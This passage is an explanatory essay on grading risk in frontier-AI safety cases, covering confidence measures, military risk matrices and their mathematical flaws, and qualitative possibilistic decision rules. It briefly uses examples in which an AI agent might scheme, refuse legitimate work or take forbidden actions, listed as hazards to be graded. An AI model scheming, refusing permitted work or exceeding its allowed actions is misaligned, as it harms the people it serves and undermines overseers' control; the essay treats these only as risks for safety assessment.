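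Barrett and colleagues still recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0, mainly because assessing confidence improves the safety case. They also suggest using several different arguments for the same claim, or putting a probability inside the claim. This fits with Bloomfield and Rushby's view in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence, and that assessors should consider the positive argument, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain.

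Assurance 2.0 also has a way to judge how much a piece of evidence adds. Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, such as one proposed by the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and it grows as the evidence becomes harder to explain without the claim.

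Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing, using invented figures. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time. Under their assumptions, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing and a 99.5% chance after it passes, so most of the confidence comes from the starting assumption. When they add a requirement that the specification be easy to test, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. The ratio inside the logarithm then rises from about 3 to about 7.5, but the final confidence rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%.

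A developer of frontier AI could make the same mistake by starting almost sure that a model is harmless and then reporting high confidence after a test that a dangerous model would also have passed. Good's measure needs probabilities, but assessors using ordinal grades can still ask how surprising the result would be if the claim were false. If it wouldn't be very surprising, the result shouldn't raise the claim's grade much, however well the developer ran the test.

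Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, weigh evidence for a broader purpose. They want the person who decides whether to deploy a model to show that they understand the case for its safety. Part of this is "tethering", which means demonstrating that the argument rests on evidence and fact. They tried their approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, where the danger is that the agent might scheme. Such a company would need to base its own argument on a safety case for the underlying model, but the researchers found that frontier developers don't currently make these available to customers.

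## Risk matrices in safety engineering

The max and min rules combine grades of one kind, such as several likelihoods or several degrees of confidence. A risk has both a likelihood and a severity, so ranking risks requires comparing harms that are unlikely but terrible with harms that are common but mild. Safety engineers often do this with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk grade to each pair of likelihood and severity grades. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known criticism of these tables, reports that organisations use them for problems as different as terrorism, highway construction and climate change.

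### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense includes a risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 standard for system safety. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates a first set of changes to that standard. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E in safety guidance published in May.

An engineer first grades the severity of the accident that a hazard could cause. The 2012 text gives these criteria, along with others for environmental damage:

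| Severity | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

An accident needs to meet only one of the criteria for a grade, so its worst effect decides its severity. This puts a $10 million loss in the same grade as a death. The department made that judgement when it wrote the definitions, and an engineer who uses the table accepts it.

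The engineer then grades the probability and looks up the risk. The numerical ranges below are an example from an appendix to the standard, and each programme has to record any numbers it uses.

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
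| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level. If there are no suitable data on how often an accident happens, the engineer relies on verbal descriptions. "Remote", for instance, means "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item".

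A probability also needs a stated exposure, such as one flight hour, one aircraft's lifetime or the lifetime of a fleet. Suppose each aircraft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident over its life. The hazard is remote for a single aircraft, so the risk is Serious. For a fleet of 500, the chance of at least one such accident is about 5%, which counts as probable, so the risk is High. An AI developer would likewise have to choose whether to grade one conversation, one model or everything it deploys in a year.

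Each risk grade determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's policy for the 2012 standard, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted by a more senior programme executive officer, and High risks by the top acquisition official of the service or agency. A representative of the system's users must also agree to any Serious or High risk. These steps must be completed before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. The department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) has since replaced the systems engineering part of that policy, and the 2023 edition of the standard defers to the department's current instructions on who may accept a risk.

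Linking each grade to a signature gives it a practical meaning that the grades in AI developers' risk reports often lack. But the table would need changes to suit frontier AI. Most of the harms that worry people would fall in the catastrophic column, where one death and a million deaths have the same grade. That column also has no Low entry, so the table doesn't allow a developer to rate the risk of a global catastrophe as "low", even at a probability below one in a million.

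### Looking up a grade and calculating one

Using the matrix requires no arithmetic. The standard labels its severity categories 1 to 4, with 1 the worst, but it could label them 10, 20, 30 and 90 without changing any hazard's risk grade, because the table assigns a grade to each pair of category definitions. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about unrelated scales, because the table applies only to these particular categories. If the department moved the boundary of "critical", it would have to reconsider the table's entries.

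Problems begin when people assume that the risk grades track likelihood multiplied by severity. Here are three invented hazards, graded with the standard's example ranges:

| Chance of the accident | Loss | Grade | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | $10 million | Serious | $20 |
| 9 in 1,000 | $900,000 | Medium | $8,100 |
| 9 in 1,000 | $90,000 | Low | $810 |

The hazard rated Serious has the smallest expected loss, one-fortieth that of the hazard rated Low. Much of this discrepancy arises because the "remote" probability level spans a factor of a thousand, while the two levels above it each span a factor of ten.

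The table also gives extra weight to severity. A frequent marginal loss and a probable critical loss both have an expected loss between $10,000 and $1 million, but the table rates the first Serious and the second High. This may well be deliberate, since an organisation can reasonably care more about a small chance of disaster than about frequent minor damage with the same average cost. In that case the table isn't wrong, but a Serious rating doesn't imply a larger expected loss than a Medium one.

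A risk matrix can be harder to defend when its ranking really does disagree with the product of frequency and severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox applied to MIL-STD-882C, an earlier version of the standard. One system spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency grade, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a ten-pound leak as marginal or critical, so the second system gets the higher risk grade. Yet the first system spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Both hazards do the same kind of damage, so a preference for avoiding disasters can't easily explain the ranking.

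Many organisations go further and multiply the grades as if they were quantities. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-level scales, the car scores 6 (2 for impact times 3 for frequency) and the plane scores 4 (4 for impact times 1 for frequency). The car therefore looks worse, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, which makes the scoring error look smaller than it is.

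As with averages, the result depends on the numbers chosen for the grades. If the highest impact grade were assigned 7 instead of 4, the plane would score 7 and move above the car in the ranking.

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), examines how the oil and gas industry uses matrices, and Krisper cites it for the point that the direction of the scoring matters. Some companies give the worst grade the highest number and others give it 1. The choice looks harmless, but it can reverse a ranking once people multiply the scores. Suppose there are five grades on each axis:

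| Hazard | Likelihood × severity, 5 is worst | Likelihood × severity, 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely, least severe | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Second-lowest likelihood, middle severity | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

In the first column of scores, a higher product means more risk, so the second hazard is worse. In the other column, a lower product means more risk, so the first hazard is worse. Both columns keep the grades on each axis in the same order.

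Most of the industry papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined also had inconsistently coloured matrices, according to a summary in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Some red cells, which marked unacceptable risks, were less risky than some yellow cells, which only called for monitoring the risk and reducing it where possible. According to the same summary, there is no scientific method for choosing the range of each grade, so many practitioners copy the ranges in their company's guidance.

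### Cox's three conditions

Cox's paper asks how far the colours of a matrix can agree with a numerical risk. It takes risk to be probability times severity, with both measured from 0 to 1. Red cells have the highest risk grade, green cells the lowest, and yellow cells a grade in between. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions that Cox proposes:

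- *Weak consistency.* Every hazard in a red cell has a higher numerical risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- *Betweenness.* If probability and severity both rise steadily and take a hazard from green to red, it passes through a cell of another colour on the way.
- *Consistent colouring.* A cell is red if its risks reach as high as those in other red cells and none is as small as a risk in a green cell. The opposite test makes a cell green. Other colours are for cells that lie between red and green or contain a mixture of high and low risks.

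Ideally, hazards with the same numerical risk would always have the same colour. No matrix can achieve this, because points of equal risk lie on a curve while the cells have straight edges. Cox therefore requires consistency only at the two extremes.

The conditions sound modest, but they settle most of the colouring:

1. *No red cell can share an edge with a green one.* Suppose they meet at a severity of 0.5, with green on the less severe side. A green hazard with severity 0.49 and probability 0.9 has a risk of 0.44, while a red hazard with severity 0.51 and probability 0.6 has a risk of 0.31. This breaks weak consistency, and a similar pair exists wherever the two colours share an edge.
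2. *No red cell can be in the row for the lowest probability or the column for the lowest severity.* These cells include hazards with almost no risk. For example, a severity of 0.9 with a probability of 0.01 has a risk of only 0.009, well below many hazards in the green corner.
3. *The matrix needs at least three colours.* With only red and green, the two would have to share an edge somewhere.
4. *The whole lowest row and lowest column must be green, and the next row and column can't contain red.* This is Cox's main theorem, and it requires all three conditions.

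For a matrix with three colours and four grades on each axis, only one pattern is left:

| Probability | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | green | yellow | red | red |
| Third | green | yellow | red | red |
| Second | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| Lowest | green | green | green | green |

A matrix with three grades on each axis also has only one possible pattern, with a single red cell in the corner. Krisper reports two possible patterns for five grades. A two-by-two matrix can't satisfy betweenness.

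Even this pattern guarantees very little for catastrophic harm. If the four probability grades are equally wide, the lowest runs from 0 to 25%, so a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. That colouring is consistent with the product of probability and severity, since 0.24 is lower than the risk of any hazard in a red cell, but no regulator would accept it. To avoid this, a developer would need much narrower grades for small probabilities.

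The MIL-STD-882E table grades a critical but improbable loss as Medium, even though its expected cost is under $10. Cox's pattern would make the entire "improbable" row Low. Cox's theorem doesn't apply exactly, because the standard puts no upper limit on a catastrophic loss. Still, if one counts only money and uses the example ranges, the table satisfies weak consistency, because every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low risk has one below $1,000. The table therefore reliably separates High risks from Low ones, but it doesn't reliably order the hazards in between.

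### How few pairs a matrix can compare

Cox states in the paper's abstract that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, "less than 10%") of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two hazards with the same grade are tied, although one could be far riskier. If their grades differ and either is yellow, the hazard with the higher grade may have the lower risk.

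In a risk matrix that meets Cox's conditions, the colours guarantee the order of two hazards only when one is red and the other is green. Suppose the hazards are spread evenly over a three-by-three matrix with equal cells. The pattern that Cox's conditions allow has one red cell and five green ones, so the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. For the four-by-four pattern it is about 22%. A matrix that breaks weak consistency can't guarantee the order even for these pairs.

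Real hazards aren't spread evenly across a risk matrix. Assessors tend to choose the middle grades, and in one analysis of information technology projects, 75% of the scores were 3 or 4 on a five-point scale. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023), a practitioner's defence, argues that this is reasonable because organisations have already dealt with risks that are both likely and severe, or have failed because of them, and nobody records trivial ones such as paper cuts. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the problem of resolution worse. If most hazards really belong in the middle of the matrix, there are even fewer pairs with one red hazard and one green, and the matrix gives little help where people most need it to set priorities.

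### Cox's reversal example

Besides having low resolution, a risk matrix can be less accurate than a coin toss, as Cox shows with a two-by-two example. The matrix's probability and severity scales both run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. A hazard is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

Now suppose that more severe hazards are always less probable, and that every hazard satisfies this equation:

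probability = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Probability | Grade | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | medium | 0.110 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | low | 0.125 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | low | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |

Every hazard in the "low" cell has a larger product than every hazard in a "medium" cell, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Hazards near the middle of the line have the greatest risk, but they are rated "low" because neither number is above 0.5. Hazards at the ends of the line are rated "medium" because one number is above 0.5, but the other is so small that the product is tiny. No hazard is rated "high", because its two numbers would have to add up to more than 1.

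A manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would therefore have the priorities exactly backwards. Choosing at random would rank a medium and a low hazard correctly half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. If probability and severity rose together instead, the same matrix would never put two hazards in the wrong order, so its accuracy depends on the hazards as well as its design.

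More severe hazards are often less frequent, though real hazards are unlikely to lie exactly on one line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many, if not most, situations where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious accidents rarer. Frontier AI probably has the same pattern, with frequent minor misuse and very rare catastrophes.

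Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that patients in Canada might catch from donated blood. They estimated each infection's prevalence among donors, using the general population for one disease, and graded its severity. Prevalence and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, the matrix made no clear error between grades. The two infections graded medium had calculated risks of 40 and 90, while those graded low ranged from about 0.003 to 3. The matrix graded a smaller risk above a larger one only when the team added four invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. The team concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data.

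The study offers limited reassurance because it covers only 12 infections and its numerical benchmark is doubtful. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100. Epstein-Barr is so much more common among donors that its calculated risk was 900 times higher. If HIV were rated a million times as severe as Epstein-Barr, instead of a thousand, HIV would have the higher calculated risk. A matrix may therefore disagree with a calculated product because the severity numbers are wrong.

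### Uncertainty, boundaries and feedback

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, grouped by the stage of assessment where they arise. Several apply to any method. Assessors working with probabilities can also forget an important factor, as Krisper acknowledges, and biases affect numerical estimates as well as verbal ones. Krisper's research group was developing its own quantitative method, so it had a stake in the comparison. Three of the problems are especially serious for a safety case.

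A risk matrix discards the assessor's uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. On the MIL-STD-882E scale, this range covers both "improbable" and "remote", so the risk is either Medium or Serious. If the assessors have to choose one cell, a reader can't tell that they considered the other. Reporting both grades would fix this and take almost no extra work. The higher grade should determine who has to approve the risk.

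Another problem is that a small change in risk can change the grade if it crosses a boundary, while a much larger change within a grade has no effect. If the chance of a catastrophic accident falls from 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, its risk drops from High to Serious. If the chance then falls by a further factor of 450, to 2 in a million, the risk is still Serious. This is a particular problem when people regrade a risk to show that a control has worked, which Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists as a common use.

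The third problem is slow feedback. Years may pass between an assessment and the event it was about, and by then the assessors may have left. People can therefore use a bad matrix for a long time without finding out. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods also have this problem. For AI catastrophes, useful feedback may never come.

### The case for keeping matrices

Cox concludes in the abstract that people should use risk matrices with caution, "and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Krisper goes further and recommends fully quantitative methods wherever possible.

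Talbot agrees with most of Cox's findings but objects that critics study badly designed matrices in isolation. Talbot says competent assessors start with threat assessments, historical data and structured expert judgement, and use the matrix only to display and roughly sort the results. They don't multiply the grades. Decisions about spending come after a separate evaluation of each risk. Talbot also thinks a list of several hundred risks usually reduces to 30 to 50, few enough for people to discuss individually.

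A risk matrix can help a team that has a day to decide which of 30 hazards to investigate first. It gives the team a common vocabulary and makes it consider likelihood and severity separately. Mistakes in the order do little harm as long as the team goes on to examine the hazards properly. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends its own tables for this kind of early sorting. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices because building one can start a useful discussion about what might go wrong, but they warn against treating the result as the decision.

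Other parts of the defence are weaker. Talbot points out that many successful organisations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones presumably do too, and Talbot found no evidence linking matrices to an organisation's long-term survival. Talbot's article also promotes software for building matrices. The critics have shown mathematically that matrices can mislead, but it is hard to know how much damage they do because, as Cox notes, little research tests whether matrices improve real decisions.

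Errors in a risk matrix matter more in a safety case than in screening, because the safety case's conclusion is supposed to justify deploying a system and no later stage will catch a wrong grade. A matrix also can't establish how many low risks amount to a medium one, a limitation that Vatanpour and colleagues quote from an international standard on risk assessment. Even if every grade is right, the matrix therefore can't show the combined risk from many routes to harm.

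### Logarithmic axes

The most promising repair is to make neighbouring grades differ by a fixed factor. Vatanpour and colleagues report that E. S. Levine proposed such logarithmic axes in 2012, mainly because equal steps put very different risks in the same grade. Vatanpour's team used logarithmic axes for their own blood data, where the frequencies differed by a factor of about a million.

If each grade of probability and each grade of severity covers a factor of ten, their product, the risk, varies by a factor of 100 within a cell. Moving one step up in severity and one step down in probability leads to a cell with the same range of risk, so all the cells on such a diagonal can share a grade. The ranges of neighbouring diagonals overlap by a factor of ten, and those of diagonals further apart don't overlap. The matrix can therefore put two hazards in the wrong order only if they are on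 neighbouring diagonals, and the lower-graded one can be at most ten times as risky as the other.

This is a large improvement. If each of the nine diagonals in a five-by-five matrix had its own grade and hazards were spread evenly over the cells, the grades would guarantee the correct order for about 61% of random pairs. Hazards that become rarer in proportion to their severity would lie along one diagonal and get the same grade, which correctly shows that the matrix can't separate them. The matrix in Cox's example gave such hazards different grades, in the wrong order.

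A related scheme for drinking water in Alberta, Canada, scores frequency and consequence numerically and multiplies the scores to place each risk in the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids worse-than-random results, but they note that it relies on the scores being valid.

That condition applies to logarithmic axes too. Someone has to establish that each step in likelihood is a factor of ten and that each step in severity is ten times as bad. The first claim is empirical, so tests or expert estimates can support it, but the second is partly a value judgement. For frontier AI, the severity axis would need several grades above a single death, perhaps one for each tenfold increase in the number of people killed. Some people would regard the death of everyone as far worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. A developer who can defend these factors is using an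 order-of-magnitude scale and can multiply likelihood by severity. Otherwise, the developer still has to decide what to do using only separate rankings of likelihoods and severities.

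## Choosing by ordinal grades of likelihood and severity

A developer that has only ranked likelihoods and severities can't multiply them, so it can't calculate an expected loss. Dubois and Prade offer a substitute based on possibility theory. It generalises the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of judging a choice by its worst possible consequence when nothing is known about how likely the consequences are.

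### The possibilistic decision rule

The rule gives each outcome the lower of its possibility grade and its severity grade, then gives the whole choice the highest of these results. If π(*s*) is the possibility of state *s* and *v*(*s*) is the severity of what happens in it, the risk grade is:

R = max over *s* of min(π(*s*), *v*(*s*))

An outcome therefore raises the risk grade only if it is both plausible and severe. Here is the earlier example of an AI agent on a company network, with invented severity grades added.

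| Outcome | Possibility | Severity | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does the work correctly | full | none | none |
| A mistake without serious harm | full | low | low |
| A refusal to do legitimate work | high | low | low |
| A failed attempt at a forbidden action | medium | low | low |
| A forbidden action with serious harm | low | high | low |
| A takeover by an outsider with serious harm | low | full | low |

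The risk grade is low. If the company learned that takeovers were easier than it had thought and raised their possibility to medium, the risk grade would also rise to medium.

Decision theorists usually state the rule in terms of utility, which grades how good an outcome is. If *u*(*s*) is the severity grade reversed, the "pessimistic utility" of a choice is:

U = min over *s* of max(ν(π(*s*)), *u*(*s*))

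This is the risk grade reversed, so the two formulas always rank choices the same way. In the example, U is high. A choice has high pessimistic utility only if every fairly plausible outcome is good. When every outcome is fully possible, ν(π(*s*)) is always "none" and the formula reduces to Wald's rule. An optimistic version needs only one plausible good outcome for a high utility, but it would be hard to defend in a safety case.

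*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013) illustrates this kind of rule with a driver who will be very late for a meeting if there is a traffic jam. A driver who is confident enough that the road is clear values the route as if the delay will be small. A driver with too little confidence values it as if there will be a jam. Between these two levels of confidence, the value of the route equals the driver's certainty that the road is clear.

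### The axioms behind the rule

Dubois and colleagues justify the rule in the manner of the statistician L. J. Savage, who in 1954 derived expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences between plans. They prove that if there are finitely many states and outcomes, anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if by the pessimistic rule:

- The person can rank all plans, with ties allowed but no cycles.
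- At least one outcome is better than another.
- Replacing one fixed outcome with a better one, in any set of states, never makes a plan worse.
- If plans G and H are each better than F, so is a plan that always gives the worse of G's and H's results.
- If F is better than G and also better than some certain outcome *y*, F stays better than G even after every result of G that is worse than *y* improves to *y*.

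The last two conditions exclude averaging. Suppose G costs $100 million if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, H does the reverse, and F costs $60 million for certain. G and H each have an expected loss of $50 million, so expected loss ranks both above F. But a plan that always gives the worse of their results costs $100 million every time, so expected loss ranks it below F and violates the fourth condition. The pessimistic rule satisfies the condition by ranking G and H below F, which a cautious regulator might welcome.

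The fifth condition is harder to accept. Suppose F costs $10 million for certain, while G costs either nothing or $22 million on a coin toss. The developer then buys a safeguard that caps G's loss at $11 million. This cuts G's expected loss from $11 million to $5.5 million, well below F's. The condition still requires F to be better, because a certain loss of $11 million would be worse than F, and G's 50% chance of costing nothing can't make up for that.

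The list does not include Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that if two plans have the same results in some states, those results must not affect which plan is better. Under the pessimistic rule, a bad result that both plans share can turn a clear preference into a tie.

Dubois and colleagues designed their approach for one-off decisions, and they describe expected utility as an average that treats a decision as if it were made repeatedly. Deploying a model is in one sense a single decision, but the model may then carry out millions of tasks, so averages can matter a great deal for common harms, though less for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

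*A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) objects to an axiom in another version of Dubois and Prade's theory. The axiom would suggest that a sure loss of $1,000 is no worse than a gamble in which a $1,000 loss and a $1,000,000 gain are equally possible. This flaw matters little for a safety case that counts only harms, but it would be serious when comparing a model's risks with its benefits.

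### The matrix this rule implies

For a single harm, the rule amounts to a risk matrix in which each cell contains the lower of its likelihood and severity grades. Comparing this matrix with the one in MIL-STD-882E requires putting the standard's severity and probability levels on the same scale. Its four severities, from catastrophic down to negligible, naturally map to High, Serious, Medium and Low. It has five probability levels, but its rows for "frequent" and "probable" are identical, so both can count as High. Each cell below gives the lower grade, followed by the standard's grade where that differs.

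| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable | High | Serious (military: High) | Medium (military: Serious) | Low (military: Medium) |
| Occasional | Serious (military: High) | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Medium (military: Serious) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Low (military: Medium) | Low (military: Medium) | Low (military: Medium) | Low |

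With the top row counted twice, the military matrix gives a higher grade in 11 of its 20 cells, always by one step, and never gives a lower one.

No other matching would make the military matrix agree with the rule of taking the lower of the two grades. A frequent negligible harm is Medium in the matrix, so "negligible" would have to count as at least Medium. An occasional negligible harm is Low, so "occasional" would have to count as Low. An occasional catastrophe could then be no worse than Low under the rule, but it is High in the matrix. The two disagree because a high grade on one axis of the matrix can partly make up for a low grade on the other, which is impossible when only the lower grade counts.

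If High and Serious are red, Medium is yellow and Low is green, the implied matrix has exactly the pattern that Cox's three conditions require for four grades on each axis. But that pattern makes the whole bottom row green, including the worst harms.

The rule therefore rates an improbable catastrophe as Low, the same as a negligible harm that happens all the time. Under the standard's example ranges, a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people would count as improbable. The expected number of deaths is 0.5, yet this risk gets the same rating as constant injuries too minor to make anyone miss a day of work. A 1 in 2 million chance of an injury that makes someone miss one day of work is also rated Low, because severity does not affect the rating once the likelihood is in the bottom grade.

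This is acceptable in a safety argument only if the bottom grade of likelihood means that the developer has ruled the harm out, or has at least shown that it is too unlikely to matter even for the worst harm on the scale. "Very low but not negligible" doesn't mean that. *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) notes that the possibilistic rule neglects extremely unusual consequences, and that the mapping between the two scales reflects a compromise between plausibility and utility. A developer could make the rule more cautious by counting "improbable" as Serious. An improbable catastrophe would then be Serious, but so would a frequent critical harm, and likelihood would hardly affect any of the grades.

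### What justifies matching the two scales

All these results assume commensurability, meaning that grades of likelihood and severity belong on one scale. Dubois and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that classical utility theory makes it too. Using expected loss also requires judging how large a harm that is sure to happen must be to be as bad as a given chance of a larger one.

In principle, a person's own preferences can determine which likelihood grade matches which severity grade. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) suggests eliciting the two sets of grades together by asking people to compare gambles, for example by finding the certain outcome they consider exactly as good as a gamble. A developer could ask its decision-makers which harm, if it were sure to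 happen, would be as bad as a "low" possibility of catastrophe. If they chose a marginal injury, low possibility would match marginal severity.

The same interview can test the rule. If low possibility matches marginal severity, the rule implies that a low possibility of critical harm, a low possibility of catastrophe and a certain marginal injury are all equally bad. Most people would presumably say that the low possibility of catastrophe is worse than the low possibility of critical harm. If so, no way of matching the two scales can represent their preferences under this rule.

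Even consistent answers would show only what those people would accept. Most people exposed to a catastrophe from an AI model don't work for the developer, and they might match the grades very differently.

Fargier and Perny (2013) show in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* how much can depend on the match. Their example, restated here in terms of harm, has two states, one more likely than the other, and four harms of increasing severity. Plan F leads to the mildest harm in the more likely state and the worst in the less likely state. Plan G leads to the second mildest harm in the more likely state and the second worst in the less likely state. The codes for the two states are 10 and 5 throughout.

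| Codes for the four harms | Risk of plan F | Risk of plan G | Safer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 7 | F |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 | G |

Both codings preserve the order of the likelihoods and of the harms. They differ only in whether the harms rank above or below the less likely state on the shared scale, and that difference reverses the choice. A developer who publishes likelihood and severity grades without saying how it matched them therefore leaves out information that can change the choice.

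### Deciding without a common scale

Fargier and Perny study how to choose between two plans, F and G, when nobody has matched the likelihood scale to the severity scale. They require that the choice depend only on which plan does better in each state, and not on how much better it does or on any third plan. Given a few basic conditions, they prove that only lifting rules meet this requirement. A lifting rule prefers F to G if the set of states in which F does at least as well as G is more likely than the set in which G does at least as well as F.

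This resembles an election in which each state votes for the plan that does better in it, and likelier states have more weight. It also has the best-known problem of elections. Suppose three states are equally probable:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | minor harm | moderate harm | severe harm |
| Plan G | moderate harm | severe harm | minor harm |
| Plan H | severe harm | minor harm | moderate harm |

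F does better than G in states 1 and 2, G does better than H in states 1 and 3, and H does better than F in states 2 and 3. Each plan loses to another by two states to one, so no plan is best under the rule. Voting theorists call such a cycle a Condorcet effect.

Avoiding cycles severely limits how plans can be compared. Fargier and Perny prove that if strict preferences are transitive and there are at least three outcomes of different value, there must be a group of states such that a plan beats another whenever it does better in all of them, and can't beat one that does better in any of them. If the assessor is totally ignorant, the group includes every state, so a plan can win only if it is at least as good as the other in every state. If ties must also be transitive and every pair of plans must be comparable, the states must be strictly ranked by likelihood. The plan that does better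 in the most likely state then wins, and the other states only break ties.

The results closely resemble a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that any method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options, if it meets a few reasonable conditions, makes one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Here, the most plausible state has the dictator's role, so the plan that does best in that state is chosen. For an AI agent, that would probably be the state in which nothing goes wrong. The company would then choose the plan that works best on a normal day and consider catastrophes only to break ties, whereas a safety case needs to consider mainly catastrophes.

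In *Qualitative decision theory*, Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade find that the same approach preserves many of Savage's axioms and is intuitively appealing, but is inconsistent with representing uncertainty by probabilities. Dubois and Fargier survey both approaches in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*. They find that purely qualitative rules tend to leave many plans incomparable, to be too adventurous because they focus on the most plausible states, or to discriminate poorly because the scale is coarse. Poor discrimination is the main weakness of the possibilistic rule.

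### Ties between unequal plans

Suppose a developer has two plans for releasing a model, and the second adds a safeguard against misuse.

| State | Possibility | Severity, plan 1 | Severity, plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works as intended | full | none | none |
| Users rely on wrong answers | full | medium | medium |
| An outsider misuses the model | medium | full | low |

Plan 2 is never worse than plan 1, and it is much better if an outsider misuses the model. But both plans have a risk grade of medium because of the wrong answers, so the developer has no reason under the rule to add the safeguard. This is another case of the drowning effect, here in a choice between plans.

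*Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a start-up owner who chooses between investing and advertising at each step. One strategy guarantees a utility of at least 0.5. Another can lead to a utility of only 0.3, with possibility 0.2. The pessimistic rule gives both strategies 0.5, because the bad result is too implausible to lower the score.

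Lexicographic refinements break such ties by looking past the worst result, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter when the first is the same. For the pessimistic rule, the method works roughly as follows:

1. For each state, write down its possibility and severity grades with the lower one first.
2. Order the states from worst to best, comparing the lower grades and then, if those tie, the higher grades.
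3. Compare the two plans' worst states. If they tie, compare the next worst, and so on until there is a difference.

In the example, the worst state under each plan is graded medium and full, so the plans tie at first. The next worst state is graded medium and full under plan 1, but low and medium under plan 2. The method therefore correctly ranks plan 2 as safer, while still using only the order of the grades.

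Fargier and Sabbadin (2003) found in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* that special expected utilities can represent such refinements. Ben Amor and colleagues build theirs from big-stepped numbers, spaced so widely that one higher grade outweighs any combination of lower ones. For the three states here, suitable numbers for both likelihood and severity are 1 for full, 0.2 for high, 0.01 for medium, 0.00001 for low and 0 for none. Multiplying likelihood by severity in each state and adding the results gives plan 1 a score of 0.02 and plan 2 a score of about 0.01. Dividing the likelihood numbers by their total would turn them into probabilities without changing the comparison.

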